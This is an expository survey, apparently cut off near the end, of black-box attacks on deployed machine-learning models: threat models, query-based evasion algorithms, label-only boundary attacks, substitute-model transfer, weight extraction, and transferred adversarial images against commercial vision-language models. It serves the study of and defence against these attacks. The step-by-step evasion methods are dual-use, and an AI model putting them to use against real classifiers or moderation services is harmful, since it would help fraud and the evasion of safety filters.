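# Attacks on Deployed Machine-Learning Systems When the Model Is Hidden

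## What does it mean to attack a model without seeing inside it?

Machine learning makes software from examples instead of hand-written rules. The product is a model, which takes an input such as a photograph and computes an output such as the name of the object in it. Companies now run models where almost anyone can reach them, behind web services that charge by the request and inside phones, cars and doorbells, but they often keep the models themselves secret. When they do, an outsider can only send inputs and look at outputs.

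Security researchers call this position black-box access. Under the right conditions, an attacker with this access can make the model give wrong answers, copy the model, learn whose records its developer trained it on, or run up its owner's costs.

### The model and its answers

A classifier, the easiest kind of model to reason about, sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as malicious and benign software. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) write most models as a function h(x) with a list of adjustable numbers θ. The input x is also a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The numbers in θ, called parameters or weights, determine which output each input produces. The architecture is the way the model's arithmetic is arranged, meaning how many layers it has and how wide each layer is. A small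 network that reads handwritten digits from 784 pixels through one inner layer of 128 units has about 100,000 weights, and commercial models have far more.

Training finds the weights. The developer collects inputs paired with the right answers, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the function's outputs are close to those answers. The weights then stay fixed, and running the finished model on new inputs is called inference. An attacker who wants to corrupt training, which researchers call poisoning, needs some access to the developer's data. An attacker targeting a deployed model doesn't need that access, and works with the model's inputs and outputs while leaving the weights unchanged.

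A classifier's raw output is usually a confidence score for each class, such as 0.91 for cat and 0.06 for fox. The class with the highest score becomes the label. A language model does something similar many times in a row. It computes a score for every possible next word fragment, then the software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The customer normally gets the text but not the scores.

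### Goal, knowledge, access, budget

A system can be secure only against a particular attacker. A threat model describes that attacker, and a useful one covers the attacker's goals, knowledge, possible actions against the system, and resources.

To classify attackers' goals, most people start from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy which the US standards agency NIST published that March. It sorts attacks by the kind of damage they do. An attack on integrity makes the model give the attacker's preferred wrong answer. The usual method against a deployed model is evasion, in which the attacker alters an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the model misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. An attack on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model itself, so stealing a model counts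 as a privacy attack in this scheme. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system. One way to do this with only black-box access is to send inputs that make the model use unusual amounts of time and electricity. For models that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse, which means getting around a developer's limits on harmful uses.

The best-known terms for attacks describe how much the attacker knows. In the NIST taxonomy, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, its architecture and the settings the developer chose for training. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study the case to find out how a system holds up against the strongest possible adversary. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. A gray-box attacker is somewhere in between, and might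 know the architecture but not the weights, or have the weights but not the training data.

The line between white-box and gray-box attacks depends on the definition. Suppose a thief copies the weights out of a phone app. Under the general NIST definition, the thief is a gray-box attacker because the training data stayed with the developer. Papernot and colleagues had called the same case white-box nine years earlier, and Vassilev and colleagues, in discussing evasion, also describe white-box knowledge as architecture and weights, without mentioning training data. These labels are therefore a rough guide, and it is safer to list what the attacker has.

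That list should include the attacker's own data. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, looking at how many images the attacker had and how closely they resembled the target model's training images. They thought the most likely attacker in practice had many roughly similar images, since anyone can collect those from the internet, but they found no published attack designed for this case. Researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker had either no data or data from the same source as the target's.

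Research and practice differ most clearly on access and query budgets. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems. About a third (32.8%) let third parties submit inputs and see the outputs, while a quarter gave outsiders no access. Asked how many queries an outsider could make, 36.5% answered none, just under 16% answered fewer than a hundred, and about as many set no limit. Only 13% gave a limit in between, and the rest did not reply. Yet of 40 papers on copying models that Grosse and colleagues compared with these answers, 25 described attacks that need between a hundred and 100,000 queries.

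These attacks still matter in practice. A system with no query limit allows a 50,000-query attack, and about 29% of the systems in the survey allow at least a hundred queries. But an operator can learn very little about a system's exposure from the term "black-box" alone. The survey ran from April to July 2023 and left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so its figures represent company-built models far better than the big public language-model services.

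A query limit is only one of the constraints on an attacker. Queries also cost money and take time, and a long run of strange ones may attract attention. Grosse and colleagues, following earlier work, argue that any threat model should include cost, because people attack when they expect to gain more than they spend.

### What the attacker gets back

Some attackers can't test an attack on the target before using it. Suya and colleagues give the example of someone writing malware to evade a victim's detector without having a copy of that detector. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (Hosseini, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calls such an attacker blind and shows that blind attacks can still succeed. The researchers trained a substitute model on 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, with 50 more to check it, and made adversarial examples against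 it. They never queried the target, a neural network, yet it output the wrong digit they had chosen in 66% of attempts, at a tenth of the largest change the image allowed. The attack relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Digits are an easy case, though, and the attackers' images came from the same collection as the target's training data.

Researchers have mostly neglected the opposite of the blind attacker, an onlooker who sees outputs but cannot choose the inputs. Grosse and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the systems in their survey allow this kind of access.

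Attackers who can query a model get more information from some services than from others. Some services return a score for every class. This is practical when there are few classes but pointless when there are tens of thousands, so many services return only the top few scores. Others return only the label; a face-recognition program, for example, may answer just "match" or "no match". Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks more coarsely into score-based attacks, which use the scores, and decision-based attacks, which use only the final label.

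Commercial services for screening images show how much this varies between products that do the same job:

- Amazon's service returns a confidence from 0 to 100 for each kind of objectionable content it finds. According to AWS's *ModerationLabel* reference page, it leaves out anything below 50 unless the customer sets another minimum.
- Microsoft's service rates an image on hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and gives each one of four severity levels, as Microsoft's *QuickStart* guide explains. Four categories at four levels allow 256 different answers, so a query yields at most eight bits of information.
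- Google's service covers five categories, listed in Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)*, and answers in words. Google Cloud gives the scale as five steps from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

More detailed answers should help the attacker, since anyone with the scores can work out the label but not the other way round. Published attacks do not yet take full advantage of this. When Suya and colleagues built an improved attack for services that return only the top score, an existing attack that used only the label mostly beat it. An operator who rounds off the scores may therefore give up less, and gain less protection, than it seems.

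Text is hard to place on this scale. A chatbot's reply omits the scores, as a bare label does, but a reply of three hundred word fragments contains three hundred successive choices, each dependent on the model's weights. One query to a language model can therefore reveal far more about the model than one query to a classifier.

### On a server or in a box

Where a model runs affects what the attacker and the provider can each observe. In the cloud, the weights stay on the provider's machines and every request is tied to an account. The provider can log requests, charge for them, limit them, compare them with earlier ones and close the account. It can also replace the model overnight for every customer, and an attack that took weeks to prepare may then stop working. The attacker sees little beyond the model's answers and what leaks through timing and traffic. However, anyone who can pay can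 use the service, and a banned customer can try to return under another name.

Putting the model on a user's device reverses most of this. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of AI on phones, point out that the developer no longer controls the environment where the model is kept. The app stores the model as a file, often in a standard format with a recognisable extension, and must load it into memory to run it. Someone holding the phone can take the file apart or copy the model from memory. Huang and colleagues distinguish attackers who control only the inputs, attackers who can read or change the stored model, and attackers who can observe the device while it computes. The first kind may be in the same position as a cloud customer. The other two could attack a cloud model this way only by breaking into the data centre or sharing its hardware. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*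 (2026), another review, notes that the most damaging physical attacks typically require the attacker to hold the device, stand close to it, or run software on it.

The maker cannot see what a buyer does with the device at home. It has no log to search and no account to close. It can write a fix, but the fix protects only those devices that go online and install it. The only thing that may favour the maker is that a device need not return scores; a lock, for example, just opens or stays shut.

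Some manufacturers add a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of the chip where the model can run without the rest of the device reading its weights. *Amulet* (2025), a design of this type, aims to limit a malicious device owner to black-box access. It does not try to stop black-box attacks, because those require only that the model work normally. Suya and colleagues use this arrangement, an encrypted model on the attacker's own hardware, as their clearest example of unlimited queries. Even if the protection works perfectly, the attacker can still mount black-box attacks, and nobody counts, bills or sees the queries.

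### A door camera and a moderation service

Two invented but ordinary products illustrate these differences. One is a camera beside a front door that compares each visitor's face with the faces the household has registered and opens the lock when it finds a match. It does all the computing on its own chip. The other is an image-moderation service. Websites send it the pictures their users post and pay a small fee for each. The service returns a score for every category of forbidden content, and the website removes pictures that score too high.

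| | Door camera | Moderation service |
|---|---|---|
| What comes back | The lock opens or stays shut | Scores for a paying customer; for someone posting a picture, only whether it stays up |
| Limits on trying | A few attempts at the door, on film; none on a unit bought in a shop | Fees, rate limits and account bans |
| Assets | The house; the residents' face data and the record of their comings and goings; the maker's model | Correct decisions; the model and the labelled images behind it; customers' pictures, account keys and money |
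| Likely attackers | Burglars, stalkers and former partners; thieves who take the camera itself; rival manufacturers | People posting banned images; competitors who want a cheap copy; people curious about the training images; thieves of account keys |

One person can have several levels of access to the same model. A burglar who tries a disguise at the victim's door learns only whether the camera accepts it, and is recorded in public while trying. A burglar who first buys the same camera can register an accomplice's face, practise at home for a month, and take only the finished disguise to the victim's door. This practice carries over to the extent that both cameras run the same weights, which is likely when a manufacturer ships one model to everybody, though the faces registered on them still differ. Similarly, someone whose picture is removed from a website learns only that it was rejected,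 but if they can guess which moderation service the website uses and open an account there, they can get a set of scores.

Recorded attacks come more from fraudsters than from mathematicians. In a NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues write that ID.me, a company that checks identities by face for American state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits. The figure counts attempts, not successes, and only those the company noticed. Prosecutors later said a New Jersey man had used wigs to help get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The report also describes a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial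 examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

### Why a secret model is not like a secret key

Hiding a design to protect it is an old idea with a poor reputation. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a professor of German in Paris, published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key, a short piece of information that the users can change at will, has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Many people handle a cipher machine, and sooner or later one of them loses it. Users can replace a leaked key in minutes, but replacing a leaked design means replacing every machine. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers may still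 keep a design secret, but they must plan as if the enemy had it.

Applied to a model, the principle suggests treating the architecture as the design and the weights as the key. Treating the architecture as the design works well enough. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, observe that a few architectures account for most deployed models, so an attacker can often guess which one is in use. Their method for recovering weights required knowing the architecture in advance. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses the case where the attacker does not know it.

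The second half works badly because weights make a poor key. They are bulky, and changing them means training again, at the same expense that led the company to guard them. They also leak through ordinary use. Engineers design a good cipher to protect its key even from an opponent who can choose any number of messages and see each one encrypted. Developers design models for accuracy, not to withstand this kind of probing, and Carlini and colleagues write that it would be "deeply surprising" if models resisted an attack that their developers never considered.

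A simple linear model shows how outputs can reveal hidden weights. Let f(x) = a·x + b, where x is a list of d numbers, a is a list of d secret weights and b is another secret number. An input of all zeros returns b. An input with a 1 in the first place and zeros everywhere else returns the first weight plus b, so the attacker can subtract b to get the weight. Repeating this for each position reveals the whole model in d + 1 queries, or 785 for an input of 784 pixels. The attacker doesn't need to break in or exploit a flaw in the code, because each correct output provides another equation about the weights. Real networks are not linear and take much more work to extract, and this method fails if the service returns only a label.

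A cipher avoids this because its output is supposed to look like noise to anyone without the key, but a moderation service has to return answers its customers can use. Cryptography can still block the other routes to the weights. Secure inference methods let a customer and a provider compute a prediction together while the customer's picture and the provider's weights both stay encrypted. As Carlini and colleagues point out, the customer still learns whatever the prediction itself reveals about the model.

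The comparison with ciphers also fails because the attacker's goal is different. Someone attacking a cipher mainly wants the key, but a burglar trying to fool the door camera doesn't need the model's weights. He needs only one wrong answer, and he may get it while the model remains secret.

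## How can an attacker fool a classifier using only its answers?

To get that one wrong answer, the attacker has to search for a small change to the input that makes the model choose another class. Researchers have developed most of the methods on image classifiers. The number of queries needed depends mainly on whether the model returns scores or only a label. Some attackers cannot query the target at all, so they develop the attack on a different model.

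### A small change and a wrong class

Write a photograph as a list x of d numbers, each between 0 and 1, and let f_k(x) be the model's score for class k. If y is the right class, an adversarial example is an image x′ for which some other class gets the highest score, while the distance between x′ and x stays within a limit ε. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, turn this into a minimisation:

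minimise L(x′) = f_y(x′) − max f_k(x′) over all k ≠ y, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

L is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. If a cat image scores 0.91 for cat and 0.06 for fox, the next-highest class, L is 0.85. The attack succeeds once L drops below zero. This is an untargeted attack, because any wrong class counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t in advance and minimises the highest score among the other classes minus the score for t. This is usually much harder, because the image has to end up in one particular class.

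Researchers mostly measure distance in one of two ways. The maximum distance (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single number, so a limit of 0.05 lets each pixel's red, green and blue values change by up to about 13 of the 255 brightness levels. The straight-line distance (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows a large change in a few places if the rest of the image stays nearly the same. Both approximate what a person would notice, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues call the choice of measure an open question in *ZOO* (2017).

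### Following the scores

A white-box attacker solves this problem with the gradient, a list of how fast L rises or falls as each number in the image increases. Software computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network, which requires the weights. The attacker then moves every number a little in the direction that lowers L and repeats the process.

An attacker with scores can measure the gradient instead. Chen and colleagues raise one number slightly, query the model, lower the same number slightly and query again:

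g_i ≈ [L(x + h·e_i) − L(x − h·e_i)] / 2h

Here e_i is a list with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, and h is a small step, 0.0001 in their experiments. This method, called finite differences, needs two queries per number. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so estimating one gradient takes 301,056 queries. Each step of an attack needs a new gradient, and an attack may need hundreds of steps. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) quote a price of $2.40 per thousand queries at Clarifai, an image-recognition company, in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. At that rate each step would cost about $720.

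ZOO avoids most of these queries by updating only 128 randomly chosen numbers at a time instead of computing a full gradient. It also searches for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, which it stretches over the photograph, leaving only 3,072 numbers to adjust. Against Inception-v3, a network trained on the 1,000 classes of the public ImageNet collection, it found untargeted adversarial examples for 88.9% of 150 images. Each image was limited to 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries at two per number. For a targeted test, Chen and colleagues chose a photograph of a bagel that had resisted the untargeted attack. Getting the network to classify it as a grand piano took 15,227 rounds, or nearly four million queries.

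Ilyas and colleagues cut the cost much further by changing every pixel at once. They add a random noise pattern u to the whole image, query, subtract the same pattern, and query again. If P is the target class's score, the estimate from n such pairs is

g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) × Σ [P(x + σu_i) − P(x − σu_i)] · u_i

where σ sets the strength of the noise. Patterns that raise the score count positively, patterns that lower it count negatively, and stronger effects get more weight. Ilyas and colleagues used only 50 queries per estimate. With so few patterns and more than a quarter of a million numbers, each estimate is mostly noise. But the noise differs from one step to the next and tends to cancel, while the small correct part keeps pointing the same way and adds up. On 1,000 ImageNet images, with a limit of 0.05 on the change to any number, the attack reached a randomly chosen target class 99.2% of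 the time, with a median of 11,550 queries. One finite-difference gradient for the same network, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, would have cost 536,406.

It turns out that an attacker can do without the gradient altogether. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, pick a pattern at random from a fixed set and either add it to the image or subtract it, a method that fits in fewer than 20 lines of code. The Square Attack uses the same idea with better-chosen patterns:

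1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour value up or down by the full ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position and set every pixel in it to a new shift of plus or minus ε, the same for the whole square within each colour.
3. Query the model. Keep the square if L fell, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat, shrinking the squares on a fixed schedule, until the label changes.

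Squares suit image networks because the early layers slide small square filters across the picture, and a square patch of constant colour fills more of these filters than the same number of scattered pixels. On ResNet-50, another standard ImageNet network, attacks took an average of 339 queries with scattered pixels and 73 with squares. The average with squares was 197 on Inception-v3 and 31 on VGG-16, an older network. The median on VGG-16 was one query, so the opening stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successful attacks. These attacks used the same limit of 0.05 as Ilyas and colleagues, but they were untargeted and had all the scores available, so their query counts are not directly comparable with the earlier figure of 11,550.

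Random search can also succeed against some defences that make a network's gradient useless to an attacker without making the network much harder to fool. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a digit classifier whose training had this effect when changes to the image were measured by Euclidean distance. A standard white-box attack, restarted 100 times, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 36.0%, while the Square Attack, a random search that doesn't use the weights, reduced it to 2.4%.

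### When most of the scores are missing

These methods assume that the attacker can see the target class's score. A service that returns only its top few classes will not normally list "dog" for a picture of skiers, so an attacker who wants the picture classified as "dog" has no score to increase.

Ilyas and colleagues got around this by starting with a photograph of a dog, which the service labels correctly, and gradually changing it to look like the skiers. Each round moves the image closer to the skiing picture, but only as far as it can go with "dog" still in the list of answers. The attack then uses the noise method to raise the score for "dog" so that the next round can move the image further. On Inception-v3, with only the top class and its score visible, this worked for 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries.

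They then tried it on Google Cloud Vision, Google's general image-labelling service. Google had not published the list of classes, which ran to several thousand. The service returned lists of varying length, with confidence scores that were not probabilities. The attack still produced a picture that looks like the skiers to a person but that the service labelled "dog" with 91% confidence. The list still included "snow", "winter" and "ice" further down. The allowed change was 0.1, twice the laboratory limit. According to *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019), the attack took about 170 gradient estimates and 20,000 queries. This was the first targeted attack on that service, but a single image can't establish a success rate.

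Without any scores, the same approach needs far more queries. Ilyas and colleagues replaced the missing score with a count. They added random noise to the current image 50 times and counted how often the classifier still returned the target label. A gradient estimate needs 50 such counts, so each step takes 2,500 queries. The median rose to 2.7 million queries, and the success rate on 100 images was 90%. Hiding all but the top score had multiplied the median by four, and hiding that score as well multiplied it by another 54. Later attacks showed that most of this second increase came from a poor method.

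### Labels only: working along the boundary

Small changes to an image give the attacker information only near the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all images where the model switches from one class to another. Farther from the boundary, every small change returns the same label. Label-only attacks therefore find the boundary and stay close to it. They keep the image in the wrong class and try to bring it as close as possible to the original.

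The attacker can easily find the boundary by bisection. They take the original image and any image with a different label, such as random noise or a photograph of the target class, and query the blend halfway between them. If the blend has the original label, the boundary lies between the blend and the other image. Otherwise, it lies between the original and the blend. Repeating this step halves the distance left to search each time, so ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between the two images.

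*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes the Boundary Attack, the first effective method for large image networks. The attack is a random walk that starts just inside the wrong class. It repeatedly takes a random step sideways and then a small step towards the original image, keeping the result only if the label is still wrong. It adjusts the step length so that about half of the sideways steps keep the wrong label, since half of all directions lead to each side near a flat stretch of boundary. On ResNet-50, the final changes were about as small as those from good white-box attacks, but the attack took 1.2 million queries per image on average. Many of these queries only refined an image that already fooled the model. In one targeted example, about 10,000 queries were enough to turn a picture of a dalmatian into one that any person would call a cat,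 while the model still labelled it "dalmatian".

The walk is slow because it throws away every rejected step. A rejected step also contains information, since it shows a direction that leads back into the original class. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both kinds. At a boundary point x they query B nearby points and compute

g ≈ (1/B) × Σ φ(x + δ·u_b) · u_b

where each u_b is a random direction of length 1, δ is a small distance, and φ is +1 if the label at that point is wrong, as the attacker wants, and −1 if it is still the original one. Each direction that leads into the wrong class goes into the sum as it is, and each direction that leads back goes in reversed. The average then points roughly straight across the boundary, which is the direction a gradient would give.

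An image made of two numbers, a and b, instead of 150,528 is enough to show a full round. Suppose the original image is (0, 0) and the model misclassifies any image for which 3a + 4b is at least 12. The attacker doesn't know this rule but knows that the model misclassifies (10, 0).

**Bisection.** The attacker queries (5, 0) and gets the wrong label. The next two queries, (2.5, 0) and (3.75, 0), return the original label, and (4.375, 0) returns the wrong one. After ten queries, the attacker has located the boundary near (4, 0), at distance 4 from the original input.

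**Direction.** Around (4, 0) the attacker tests four directions with δ = 0.1:

| Direction u | Point queried | Label | What goes into the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (4.1, 0) | wrong | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (4, 0.1) | wrong | (0, 1) |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | (3.92, −0.06) | original | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | (4.06, −0.08) | original | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The sum is (1.2, 2.4), and dividing by four gives (0.3, 0.6). Scaling this to length 1 gives (0.45, 0.89). The true direction across the boundary is (0.6, 0.8), so the estimate from four labels is off by about ten degrees.

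**Step and return.** The attacker moves from (4, 0) in this direction by 4, the current distance to the original, and reaches (5.79, 3.58). The attacker uses one query to confirm that the label there is wrong, then runs another ten-query bisection along the line back to the original at (0, 0), ending near (2.19, 1.36). This round of 25 queries has cut the distance to the original from 4 to 2.58. The closest point on the boundary is 2.4 away. The next round starts from the new point.

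On real images, Chen and colleagues test 100 directions in the first round and more in later rounds. Bisection never lands exactly on the boundary, so one label tends to be more common among the nearby points, and this imbalance adds noise to the estimate. They correct for it by subtracting the average φ from each φ value before summing.

The table compares the two label-only attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. It converts the median straight-line distances that Chen and colleagues report into a typical change per colour value, in brightness levels out of 255.

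| Attack and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 24 | 21 | 1.8 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 6.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 58 | 54 | 27 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 47 | 25 | 7.2 |

A change of one or two levels is invisible in most photographs, so a few thousand labels are enough to get some wrong answer for a typical image. Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, a rate at which 5,000 queries take under three minutes. Forcing a particular wrong answer takes many more queries. When Chen and colleagues instead measured the largest change to any number, their targeted attack's median was 0.091 after 20,000 queries, still above the 0.05 that Ilyas and colleagues allowed.

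Research since then has mostly tried to learn more from each label. As *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes, the attacker still finds a boundary point and then refines it until the query budget runs out. One family of methods searches for the direction from the original image in which the boundary is nearest. Measuring the distance to the boundary in a given direction takes a full bisection, but checking whether a slightly different direction is better takes only one query. The attacker goes the same distance in the new direction and sees whether the label is still wrong. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum to this search. The method keeps a running average of past moves and estimates the gradient at the point where that average would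 take the search next, instead of at its current position. It needed fewer queries than 13 earlier attacks on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. A second version that also uses models the attacker has downloaded as a guide did better still.

### Practising on another model

Those hints work because adversarial examples often transfer between models. An attacker who has a substitute model can compute its gradient exactly and make adversarial examples without querying the target.

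Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to train a substitute with very little data. For a target that reads handwritten digits, the attacker collects about a hundred sample digits, queries the target for their labels and trains a first, poor substitute on them. The attacker then makes new images by moving each existing one slightly in the direction that changes the substitute's output fastest, queries the target for their labels, which show where its boundaries run, and retrains the substitute. Each round doubles the collection, from 100 images to 200, 400 and 800. Querying random noise did not work, probably because noise looks nothing like the images the target was built for. The choice of layers in the substitute made little difference.

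Once the substitute is trained, the attacker can compute adversarial examples with one formula: x′ = x + ε · sign(g), where x is the original image and g is the gradient of the substitute's error with respect to x. This changes each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. A network hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained models for its customers, misclassified 84.24% of the images that Papernot and colleagues made this way.

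The most widely quoted figures come from *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016). After 800 queries, a model on Amazon's machine-learning service misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial digits, and a model on Google's prediction service misclassified 88.94%. The researchers had uploaded a standard set of 50,000 digits to each service, which trained a classifier automatically, and they then attacked it using only its labels. The classifiers were weak, getting about 8% of ordinary digits wrong. The value of ε was 0.3, or 77 of 255 brightness levels. A change of that size is easy to see, but a person can still read the digit. Any wrong answer counted as a success. According to Amazon's documentation, its service used logistic regression, a simple type of model with a single layer of weights, and the best substitute in the experiment was of the same type.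 The results showed that a hidden model on a commercial platform could be attacked through its labels, but they are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed against a company's own large image model.

Substitutes still have the advantage that an attacker can reuse them for many images. In the experiment, the researchers used 800 queries to build the substitute, then attacked 10,000 images without any more searching on the target. HopSkipJump and the Square Attack need a new round of queries for every image.

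### Why transfer happens, and when it fails

Two models trained for the same task have to separate the same classes, so their decision boundaries lie in similar places. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients of their substitute models were correlated with those of the target.

The correlation doesn't have to be strong. Suppose the target responds equally to all 150,528 numbers in a photograph, and the substitute's gradient has the correct sign for only 55% of them. If an attacker moves every number by ε in the direction given by the substitute's gradient, 55% of the changes help and 45% hurt, for a net gain of 10% of what a white-box attacker would get from the same step. Random signs would typically give a net effect of about 0.26%, which is one divided by the square root of 150,528. A substitute that is barely better than chance on each number is therefore almost forty times as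 effective as noise. Real networks are less regular than this, but the calculation shows why a crude copy can be good enough.

How well an attack transfers depends first on the kinds of model involved. Papernot and colleagues made adversarial images of digits for five kinds of classifier and tried them on the others. More than 94% of the examples transferred between two logistic regression models, and at least 49% transferred between two deep networks. Deep networks were the hardest to fool with examples made on other kinds of model, misclassifying 0.82% to 38.27% of them. Decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no tests, misclassified 47.20% to 89.29%.

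Targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses which wrong class the model outputs, transfer much less well than untargeted ones. An image can leave the right class by crossing the boundary almost anywhere, so a rough direction is enough. To enter a chosen class, it has to reach a particular region, which two models may place differently even if their boundaries for "cat" are similar. In the ZOO experiments on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues gave the substitute the same architecture as the target, which favours the attacker. The simple one-step formula then fooled the target 76.1% of the time when any wrong class would do, but only 11.48% of the time when the attacker chose the class. ZOO, which queries the target directly, succeeded 100% and about 97% of the time, respectively. On Clarifai's service, an earlier team that attacked several ImageNet models at once got only 18% of its targeted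 examples to transfer, which Ilyas and colleagues cite as a reason to query the target instead.

Using several substitutes helps because a change that fools many models is less likely to exploit a quirk of any one of them. A few queries also help by showing the attacker which attempts have worked. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) combines both. Its attack makes a change that works on 20 public models together, tries it on the target, and adjusts how much each model counts before the next attempt. On Google Cloud Vision, it changed the top label for 91 of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries per image and no pixel value changing by more than 12 on a scale of 0 to 255. The test was lenient because any new top label counted as a success, and Google's labels overlap. For example, the list for the skiing picture in the 2018 attack included both "dog" and "dog like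 mammal".

### Transfer to commercial vision-language models

Much of the recent work on transfer targets vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text. The weights of the leading models aren't public, but many image encoders are open. These networks turn a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. Some, such as CLIP, do the same for captions, so that a picture and a matching caption get similar lists. An attacker can alter a photograph until several open encoders produce numbers that describe something else, and then submit it to the commercial model.

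Images altered to fool open models can also fool hidden ones to some extent. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) gives a small demonstration in which cat pictures altered to fool the open model Florence-2 led OpenAI's GPT-4V to report dogs. *ADVEDM* (2025) used four open encoders to alter 100 photographs by up to 16 of 255 levels, then tested them on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. Its two attacks succeeded about 20% and 30% less often than in gray-box tests.

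Getting a chosen wrong answer is harder than getting any wrong answer, by as wide a margin here as for classifiers. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) fooled Claude 3.5 on 67% of images, but got it to describe the content the attacker wanted on only 26%. An earlier method, M-Attack, achieved 52% and 7% respectively, so targeted transfer is improving faster than untargeted transfer.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) includes the most recent target in this group of tests, GPT-5.4, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Plain transfer was less effective on the commercial models than on open ones because the commercial models differ more from the substitutes. In the comparison on commercial models, every attack therefore uses several substitutes at once and randomly varies the image at each step so that the change doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. With these additions, the new method did better than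 earlier ones on all three models.

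## How well do such attacks work on real services and devices?

Most published success rates come from tests on models that researchers ran on their own computers. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*, argue that such tests implicitly gave the attacker access that no customer of a remote service has. Results on real products vary much more. Some attacks fail on almost every product, a few work every time, and the simplest often do as well as the more sophisticated ones.

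### Image services

Before a photograph reaches the model in an online image classifier, the customer's software usually compresses it as a JPEG file, and the service decompresses it and shrinks it to the size the model takes, often 224 by 224 pixels. In many published tests, however, the attack code changed the pixel values after the shrinking, right at the model's input. In the 2025 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues identify this mistake in the code for the Square Attack, in SimBA (the random-pattern method of Guo and colleagues), and in work as recent as 2025.

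The shortcut matters because JPEG compression discards fine detail, which can include part of the attacker's change. A 12-megapixel photograph also contains 36 million numbers, compared with about 150,000 in the shrunken version, so an attacker working on the full photograph has far more to search. One method, the Bandits Attack, sent the model brightness values below 0 or above 255, which an ordinary image file cannot hold.

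To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, and allowed 1,000 queries per photograph and a change of at most 0.05 to any number. They ran three attacks on local models and then through a service that decoded and shrank each picture first:

- SimBA succeeded about 5% of the time in both settings and usually ran out of queries, so it reveals little about the difference.
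- The Square Attack succeeded less often through the service and needed more queries.
- The success rate of Bandits, which estimates gradients from noise and reuses the estimate from the previous step, fell sharply. The shrinking step samples only some of the pixels, and changing any of the others has no effect on the score, so the attacker measures a gradient of zero there.

Wu and colleagues describe these as attacks on "cloud APIs", but the target appears to have been DeepAPI, an imitation service they wrote themselves, which runs three standard public models. They mention Google Cloud Vision only for its file formats and prices. Because the experimenter knows which model is behind a replica, it is useful for isolating the effect of compressing and shrinking images, but it can't show how well Google's or Amazon's service resists attack. A commercial service may also withhold scores and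 close suspicious accounts. However, the attacks in this test made no allowance for the shrinking. An attacker who expects it could guess the model's input size and change the picture in blocks large enough to survive being shrunk.

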